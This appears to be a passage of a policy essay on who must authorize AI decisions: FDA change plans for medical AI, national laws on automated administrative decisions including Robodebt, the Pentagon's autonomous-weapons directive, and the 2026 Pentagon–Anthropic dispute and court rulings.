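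The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes each change the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed beforehand, and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 and kept the same three parts.

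One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care providers diagnose them. The manufacturer tested it with one particular camera, and its plan would extend the program to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. When two new smartphones come out, the manufacturer checks them against the specification and tests the program on them. The results match the original performance, so the manufacturer updates the label, tells its users, files the records and releases the new version without asking the agency.

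The same manufacturer then wants to offer the program directly to patients, who would photograph their own lesions and learn whether to see a dermatologist. This requires a new application even if the model is unchanged, because patients using it alone would face risks the plan did not address. The FDA distinguishes between changes in much the same way in its other examples.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
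|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms with no meaningful loss of sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable, instead of detecting it |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a group of patients with one condition | The same retraining, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding-tube X-ray reader | Better detection, and more types of X-ray machine | Looking for collapsed lungs as well |
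| Cancer imaging system | Faster detection with no loss of accuracy | Use on a new group of patients |

A manufacturer that departs from its change plan risks seizure of its product or an injunction. The FDA will also consider plans that let a device update itself, and it suggests that manufacturers set limits on such updates. When the guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the agency had approved change plans but no device that adapts by itself.

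Some changes that sound minor still require a lot of evidence. The manufacturer of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, later paired its system with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new trial of this version, which ran at eight primary care sites over nine months in 2023.

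### From assisting a doctor to deciding alone

Suppose the manufacturer of the skin program proposed a plan for it to advise doctors at first and diagnose by itself once it was accurate enough. Section 515C does not mention this case. But when the FDA has cleared a device because it resembles an older one, the law requires the changed device to stay "substantially equivalent" to the older one, and the FDA compares intended uses when it judges equivalence. The agency applies this limit to all plans, so every change must keep the device within its intended use. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* reports the same limit in the 2025 version of the guidance.

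It is not entirely clear whether removing the doctor changes the intended use. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, listed a move from "an aid in diagnosis" to a "definitive diagnosis" as a change related to intended use. But a footnote limited that phrase to changes within the use the FDA had already approved, and the paper left open the possibility that a plan might cover some of them. A manufacturer with a broadly worded approval could therefore try to argue that its plan may remove the doctor.

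The later guidance leaves very little room for that argument. Plans should generally also keep to the device's indications for use, which state who may use it, on whom and for what. The FDA thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a change to these would be safe. It allows a modest exception, such as naming an additional compatible component. According to JD Supra, the draft guidance for devices of all kinds also generally excludes changes that need new clinical data. Removing the doctor would need such data, because a trial of an assistant measures how well the doctor and the program do together, whereas the IDx-DR trial measured the program alone.

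A manufacturer would therefore have to go back to the FDA before letting an assistant decide by itself. For now, a plan can allow changes that improve how well a device does its job, but not changes that expand that job. The guidance is not legally binding, so the agency could relax this limit without a vote in Congress. The benefits office had no such rule to stop the drift into automatic refusals.

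### Approval by resemblance

IDx-DR went through the FDA's "de novo" route, which is for novel devices of low to moderate risk. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that this created a new category, in which later products can be cleared by showing substantial equivalence to IDx-DR. The weakness of this route is that small differences can add up. If the FDA clears a second device as close enough to the first and a third as close enough to the second, the third may be quite unlike the device tested in the original trial.

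Congress closed part of this gap: a version that a manufacturer has changed under a plan cannot serve as the comparison for someone else's device. But the FDA accepts the changed version as a comparison once it has gone through a later clearance. The conditions attached to the IDx-DR category are a better protection, because they require every new entrant to supply its own clinical data. For example, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a competing device in more than 1,200 patients, though several of the researchers work for the device's maker.

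The de novo route also settles a question of principle only once, in the first case. After 2018, a company with another retinal program had to show that it worked, but nobody had to ask again whether software should diagnose eye disease without a specialist. The route requires no public hearing, so people with diabetes had less chance to object than the neighbours of a proposed reactor did.

### After the sale

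Once a screening program is in use, its false alarms are easier to detect than its missed cases. A specialist examines every patient the program flags and finds the false alarms. Nobody examines the patients it clears, so a missed case may come to light a year later, when the patient's sight fails, or never. The trial could count missed cases only because experts had graded every participant.

The FDA's conditions for IDx-DR don't require anyone to repeat that exercise in ordinary use. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they plan to monitor real-world performance beyond what the general rules require and, if not, why they don't need to. A manufacturer can therefore answer that such monitoring is unnecessary, if it can justify that. *AI as health care*, a 2026 commentary by Scott, Prebula and Kontos from the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists new frameworks for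 evaluating real-world performance among the things the agency has still to produce. Having experts re-read photographs from a sample of cleared patients each year would fill most of this gap at little cost. It would also catch a decline in performance caused by changes in the patients or the camera operators, which no advance approval can rule out.

### What patients want

On the form recording its reasons in 2018, the FDA noted under the heading for patient perspectives that the application had included no specific information on them. The omission broke no rule, since Congress asked the agency to judge whether devices are safe and effective, not whether people want a machine to make the diagnosis. The FDA did ask a panel of patients about AI devices in general in October 2020, but its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still describes information about patient preferences as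 voluntary.

The best defence is that each patient can decide for herself. She knows her eyes are being photographed, and she can refuse without affecting anyone else. This is much closer to consent than what the benefits claimant had, and her doctor has no reason to hope for a particular result. The defence is weaker where no eye specialist is within reach, because there she must choose between the program and no examination at all. Those are also the places where the program is most useful. Most people would probably choose it, and the FDA was right to allow it, but a patient who accepts the only test available may still prefer a doctor.

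### Chatbots and prescriptions

All of this depends on the device having a short list of possible answers. A generative AI system, which composes its own text, has no such list, and a trial of 900 patients could not cover everything it might tell them. A manufacturer that builds on another company's language model also cannot easily describe future changes to the model in advance, because the other company makes them. The FDA consulted its outside advisers about generative AI devices in November 2024, and about such devices for mental health a year later.

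In 2026 the agency has concentrated on loosening the rules for software that leaves the decision with a clinician. Scott and colleagues describe these as tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. The law already exempts some of them from regulation as medical devices. This approach assumes that clinicians will keep reviewing the recommendations. A busy doctor who approves nearly every suggestion has handed over much the same decision that IDx-DR makes, but to software that was not held to IDx-DR's trial, pass marks or limits on use.

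Prescribing goes further than diagnosis because the patient receives a drug. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which a system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, a simple form of staged approval. Utah could authorize the pilot because American states, not the FDA, decide who may prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs only if the FDA approved it as a device and the state authorized it to prescribe.

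## Must a legislature permit fully automated government decisions?

Utah could let software renew prescriptions because state law decides who may prescribe. Whether a government may automate its own decisions also depends on the law, but the starting point is stricter. An official may do only what the law allows, while a private person may do anything it does not forbid. If a tax inspector demands a fine that no statute provides for, nobody has to pay it, however reasonable the amount. Statutes also tend to give a power to a particular person or office, such as "the Secretary" or "an officer". When an office passes the work to a machine, it is unclear whether the machine's output counts as an exercise of that power.

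In the English case *Carltona* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that civil servants may use powers that Parliament gave to a minister. It reasoned that no minister could take thousands of decisions personally, and that the minister still answers to Parliament for what the staff do. The first reason applies equally to computers, but the second applies less well, because a minister can question a civil servant about a decision and discipline her for it.

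In 2017 a British tax tribunal cancelled a late-filing penalty because the statute required an officer to impose it and a computer had done so. Parliament responded in the Finance Act 2020, years after the computer had started issuing penalties. The Act lets the tax authority use a computer for anything an officer could do and treats this as having always been the law.

### Keeping machines away from discretion

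Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as worded in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose the outcome, for example whether to revoke a licence. It has a margin of judgement when the courts leave an assessment largely to the authority, as with marking a state exam. Section 35a took effect on 1 January 2017, and Ludwigs and Velling trace it to a reform of tax procedure.

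The bar on automating discretionary decisions is sensible because legislatures grant discretion so that somebody can respond to cases the rules did not foresee, while a program with fixed criteria decides every case by rules set in advance. The parliament of the German state of Baden-Württemberg also required authorities, in its own section 35a, to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic process would miss (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2021).

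The "legal provision" that Section 35a requires can be a ministerial regulation made under a statute, so parliament need not vote on each use. German social security law has its own clause letting an office automate a decision unless the case calls for an official. Income tax law has a similar rule, and a taxpayer can bring in an official by filling in a box on the return. In Germany, the benefits office could probably automate many of its refusals without any new law.

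Bavaria has gone further and allowed AI to make discretionary decisions, in principle across the whole administration. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the minister Florian Herrmann named subsidies, public contracts, admission to markets and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses. He argued that people also make decisions that fail in court. The Greens' Johannes Becher called the law a blank cheque, and the Social Democrat Horst Arnold predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only move the bureaucracy into the courts. Citizens can still sue, but a lawsuit is a slow way to get the attention an official would have given the case at the start.

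Austria has required a human to approve every formal decision. According to the explanatory notes to a reform bill, published by the Austrian parliament (Parlament Österreich), full automation cannot meet this requirement. On 23 September 2026 the lower house voted to let authorities issue written decisions automatically, by fixed rules or by AI. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the three governing parties voted for it, the Freedom Party and the Greens voted against, and approval by the upper house looked like a formality. The minister responsible gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples.

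The bill also covers benefits granted without an application, as family allowance already can be in Austria, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, complained that nobody on the committee could say which AI systems authorities would use, where these would run or who would control them. The party had voted against the bill and had a motive to make its opponents look careless, but the gap it identified is real, because a legislature that does not know what kind of system it is permitting has not judged whether that system is fit to decide.

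### The European rule and its exceptions

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers both companies and governments. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The contract and consent exceptions do not fit benefits claims well, so public bodies mostly rely on authorizing laws. This in effect leaves authorization to legislators and obliges them to protect the people concerned.

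French legislators used this exception in 2018, and opponents challenged their law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect. They argued that letting algorithms make individual decisions alone meant abandoning the state's power to make rules. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council disagreed, because the algorithm could only apply rules and criteria that the authority had set in advance. It also relied on the law's safeguards, which required authorities to tell people that an algorithm had decided, explain its main features on request, keep sensitive data out of it, and have a human consider any appeal.

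The Council itself added the condition that an authority must control its system well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in the particular person's case. A system that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and validation therefore may not be the sole basis of a decision. A model that keeps learning from each day's claims fails this test. A model that is trained once and then frozen passes, but the duty to explain may still rule it out if nobody can say why it refused a particular claim. That duty is probably the more serious obstacle for today's AI systems.

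Britain gave permission much earlier and with fewer conditions. The Social Security Act 1998 allows the minister's decisions to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Its drafters presumably had in mind machines that calculated pensions, but the clause also covers a model that refuses disability benefits. It does require a human to be responsible, but only for operating the computer, not for the individual decision.

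Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations no longer need to fit a decision into one of the three exceptions unless it relies on sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The restrictions apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement", and a minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A British authority still needs a legal power to decide, so the 1998 Act matters more now that data protection law is less restrictive.

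### Is it a decision if nobody made it?

Australia's courts have dealt most directly with whether a machine's output is a decision. In 2014 an official at the Australian tax office entered details into a template system, which produced a letter offering to accept about $839,000, interest included, from a taxpayer named Pintarich. He paid. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that nobody had decided to waive the rest of the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court agreed by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that no official had gone through that process.

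Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, observing that complex decisions made without human mental processes were quickly becoming common. He thought the law should not let an agency disown a letter it had sent. I find his view more persuasive, because Pintarich had arranged his affairs around the letter and had no way of knowing what had happened inside the agency. The majority's rule can also make it harder for people who receive unfavorable letters to get a review, since in Australia the right to a review usually depends on there being a decision.

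Parliament can avoid the problem by declaring that a computer's output counts as the official's own decision. By 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions letting computers make decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to the Senate from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. Parliament had added them piecemeal, often without safeguards.

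### Robodebt

Robodebt, the unlawful debt scheme that Lazar discusses, ran from 2015 to 2019. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. A student who worked full-time all summer and claimed benefits only during term would appear to have hidden income and would have to prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

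Sheehy and Ng report in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that the errors affected more than 450,000 people. Some lost their homes, and some took their own lives. Recipients did not know a program had made the calculation, so they assumed a person had checked it and that it was right. Santow and Sacher (2026) put the cost to taxpayers of addressing the injustice at about $2 billion.

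Australian social security law already let the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treated those decisions as the department head's own. The Robodebt scheme therefore had general permission to automate. It was unlawful because average income is not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight, and the law gave nobody, human or machine, the power to demand repayment on that basis. The royal commission into the scheme reported in July 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government*, it recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path for people to seek review.

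The government accepted the commission's recommendations in full or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but Australia still has no such framework. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop one. On 7 September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as before parliament and records its introduction and second reading on that day.

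Meanwhile, Parliament had passed changes in August 2026 that expanded automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent disabilities. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the scheme's chief executive may arrange for computers to take decisions, including ones that involve discretion or judgement. The chief executive must first publish a procedure that lists sets of objective circumstances and fixes a yes or no outcome for each. For example, the system might approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the person's existing plan. A human decides any case that fits none of the listed sets.

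The chief executive in effect exercises the discretion once, in advance, for everyone. Courts normally object when officials commit themselves beforehand to how they will use a discretion, but here the statute allows it. Sending unusual cases to a human is a good safeguard, and perhaps better than the German approach, which bars automation even in easy cases whenever the law contains any discretion. But it only works if the list covers the unusual cases. A person can match every listed circumstance for refusal and still need support for a good reason that nobody thought to include.

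Brennan and colleagues, writing in May while the bill was before the Senate, said they knew of no Australian law that authorized automation so broadly. They pointed out that the minister could extend it by instrument to any other provision of the scheme's legislation, and so in theory automate all of it. Parliament can strike down the minister's instruments but not the chief executive's procedures. The group also worried that only the chief executive could replace a computer's decision. Every correction would then go through one office, and this might block internal review, because the chief executive cannot review her own decisions.

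The government replied that people keep any review rights they would have had against a human decision. Under its changes to the bill, the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review will follow in 2029 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The Senate's final amendments required the agency to explain any debt and give the person 28 days to respond, which would have helped many of Robodebt's victims. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, counted 28 senators in favour of the bill and 12 against, with 36 not voting.

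### Ways around the permission

Most of these rules apply only when no human takes part, so an office can avoid them by keeping someone to confirm what the machine proposes. The Australian memorandum notes that a computer that only assists a decision-maker, for example by recommending an outcome, generally needs no statutory authority. That is reasonable if the person can reject the recommendation. But under the government's plan for NDIS assessments, staff would interview the applicant and enter the answers, and a tool would then produce a budget that staff could not change. They could only ask for another assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson said that this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry it out. Brennan and colleagues answer that human involvement makes a process less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome.

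A tool that officials cannot override already decides how much care older Australians receive. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were classified for less support. There had been 834 requests for internal review. The Senate had passed a bill to guarantee that humans could override the tool, but the lower house had not. The harder case is an official who may overrule the system but almost never does, because legislators cannot tell from an organisation chart whether her approval is a real check.

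Splitting the work between two organisations can also hide an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold banks a score for the probability that someone would repay a loan. When a bank refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score to the applicant, because the agency would not be the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated it.

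The ruling concerned private lending, but a benefits agency that buys risk scores is in much the same position, so a legislature may have to authorize the score as well as the decision letter based on it. The ruling leaves room for argument about how strongly a decision must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, and an office that gives a score some weight alongside other evidence could fall on either side.

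The last weakness is that a permission can be so general that it settles almost nothing. The British clause of 1998 and the Austrian bill both let authorities choose what to automate and with what kind of system, and people may never find out what they chose. Mark and Morison (2025) report in *Governing AI Decision-Making* that the Dutch public register lists only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies had disclosed to auditors. In Australia, iTnews reports, the information commissioner examined 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, and only four of them said on their websites that they did so. By Lazar's test of publicity, an authority hardly has a right to decide if people cannot trace that right.

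### The American position

The United States has no general rule like section 35a, so the question falls under older doctrines about delegation. When Congress gives power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and on questions of great importance it must be very explicit. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* suggests applying similar limits to AI, with some decisions reserved for people. The courts have interpreted the intelligible principle requirement so generously that they have not struck down a federal statute for violating it since 1935. Delegation doctrine therefore restrains agencies mainly by making them show where Congress gave them the power.

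Once an agency has a power, it must still delegate that power to the AI system. US courts generally presume that an agency head may delegate work to subordinates but not to outsiders, unless Congress has allowed it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let the communications regulator rely on a private company to help calculate charges for a telephone subsidy, because the regulator kept the final say. An AI system is neither a subordinate nor an outsider, and the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that it is closer to a measuring instrument, because officials still choose its goal. The comparison works well for a system that makes forecasts, but it is less convincing for one that weighs evidence and composes its own reasons, particularly if a private supplier can change the system without the agency's knowledge.

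American law puts more weight on procedure. Agencies must usually publish proposed rules, take comments, and give their actual reasons for what they do, not reasons they think of later. Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld an order against the system because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the change. The patients and judges could all understand that issue, and the court did not have to decide whether the algorithm was any good.

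### What a statute adds

Patients could decline IDx-DR, but nobody can decline a tax assessment or the only benefits office in the country, so certifying a government system doesn't establish who gave it power over people. A statute can establish that. It also makes a named official legally responsible for the result, gives the affected person something to appeal against, and sets limits that a court can enforce against the agency. The legislative process lets opponents put their objections on the record before the system starts, as they did in Vienna and Munich.

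Unlike a parliament, regulators can test a model, notice when a supplier has replaced it, and check whether the official in charge ever overrules it. A parliament also cannot make software follow the law. In 2025 Australia's ombudsman found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments, in a report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Parliament had changed the law, but the computer system still applied the old rules. A statute would protect people better if it required outside technical approval for each use and suspended permission whenever the system or the law changed.

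A general clause in legislation should be enough to let a program pay a claim that plainly meets fixed rules. Automating refusals or discretionary judgements needs a legislative vote that names the kind of decision. Sheehy and Ng propose that AI may approve claims but must pass every proposed refusal to a human, and they would give rejected applicants an advocate by default. Brennan and colleagues would likewise allow machines to exercise discretion only where it clearly benefits the person. I would start with these limits too. A legislature could later choose to automate refusals, but its members would have to vote for that explicitly, after seeing evidence from the automated approvals.

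## Who must approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own?

American rules on weapons that choose their own targets come mainly from the Pentagon, without a vote in Congress. The central one is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that early September deadline, so parts of the 2023 procedure may be out of date.

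### Two reviews

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which starts once the early design work is done. Three must approve it again before troops can use it in operations. A working group of staff from across the department supports both reviews.

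| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training allow this |
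| Control of an attack | The weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator; the design accounts for risks to non-targets | Operators understand the weapon and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have covered those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
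| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in conditions and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Both reviews also cover the department's ethical principles for AI. Like the two-step licensing of nuclear reactors, the process relies on promises at the first step and evidence at the second, but outsiders cannot request a hearing at either weapons review.

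### Exemptions, changes and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that protect deployed drones under the same conditions, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. These systems still go through the ordinary procurement process, and officials must document why each one is exempt. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. It also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

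The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense, because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to police. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes drones made by Anduril that can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The exemption depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, so the same drone could be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its instructions. But the directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption without senior approval.

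It can also be unclear who chose the target. In one of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks, or whether that search would make the weapon autonomous.

Software that proposes targets is a bigger problem because the directive regulates weapons, and such software may not count as one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Otherwise, a program could choose nearly everything an army strikes without review by the three officials, as long as a person confirmed each choice.

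A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Adding autonomy to an existing weapon also requires review unless an exemption applies. The directive doesn't specify how large a difference must be, so a weapon whose makers retrain its software every few weeks could change a great deal without any single change triggering another review. Medical devices can change in a similar way when the FDA clears each one by comparison with the last.

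In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. A waiver removes the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require anyone to announce it. The waiver clause does not mention the parts of the directive that set general requirements for testing, a legal review and human judgment.

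### What "human judgment" requires

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike, though people often assume otherwise. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Defense Department's policy. The revision kept the same approach.

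The directive calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment without defining them. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander might satisfy it by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then launching a weapon that finds the individual targets itself. That flexibility is defensible for a weapon hunting submarines in an empty stretch of ocean. It also means the three officials decide what the standard requires each time they apply it.

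### What outsiders know

The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, and in 2023 it was still unclear whether any had, according to Breaking Defense. The public has no count of waivers. Just Security found no reports of the United States fielding an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement ruling it out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has discouraged such weapons or whether the exemptions cover everything the services have wanted so far.

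Congress has mostly asked to be informed about autonomous weapons rather than to approve them. The defence authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the next year's act requires periodic reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither act gives Congress a vote on a particular weapon, although it can refuse to fund one. In 2026 a Senate panel went further and approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

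The Pentagon can permit a machine to choose whom to kill under a policy it wrote for itself, while Germany's parliament had to pass a law before an office could automate a parking fine. Congress could regulate these weapons by law, since the US Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. The usual explanation for leaving the decision to the Pentagon is that the president commands the armed forces and wars move too fast for legislation, but a general rule, such as a legal duty to hold the senior review, would not slow down any battle.

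Even a vote in Congress would not represent the people most at risk, who are mostly foreigners. International law is the natural place to protect them, but progress has been slow. Parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but they work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security reports that experts were still discussing draft text in 2025 and that the main goals remained unmet by mid-2026, partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

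### Anthropic's two limits

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over whether a private company could add its own limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off.

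That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26.

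The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline over a gap in their safeguards.

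### Who may set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people should make those decisions, "not unelected tech executives". His under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If Michael's account is accurate, the objection is serious, because an officer in combat should not need a supplier's permission and voters cannot remove the supplier.

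Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes have grave consequences, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage limits.

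A company that declines to sell its product for some purpose is acting within its own authority, much like a developer that halts its own training run. Its refusal does not stop the government from buying elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The argument about vetoes would be stronger if there were only one capable supplier, or if all the suppliers jointly imposed the same limits.

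Hegseth's argument also depends on elected representatives having set the limits that matter. For autonomous weapons, "lawful" means consistent with the law of war and a small body of statutes, and the other limits are in a directive that the Pentagon can amend or waive. Anthropic's contract was filling a gap that Congress had left, though weakly, because a company can drop its limits under commercial pressure, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. What Anthropic knew about Claude's failures was still worth hearing, because the officials who review a weapon have to verify that it works under realistic conditions, and a developer's warning that its model is not ready is evidence about that.

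### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law at issue lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers when an adversary might sabotage national security systems, but it does not let him bar contractors from unrelated business with a company.

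The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to models once the military had them. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining complaint was that it could not trust the company. Lin doubted that this fear was genuine. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier.

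The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing tasks the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This concern has some merit, because the military depends on its supplier for each new version, even if nobody can alter the old one. However, the Pentagon tests new versions before using them, and a hidden flaw is a risk with any AI company.

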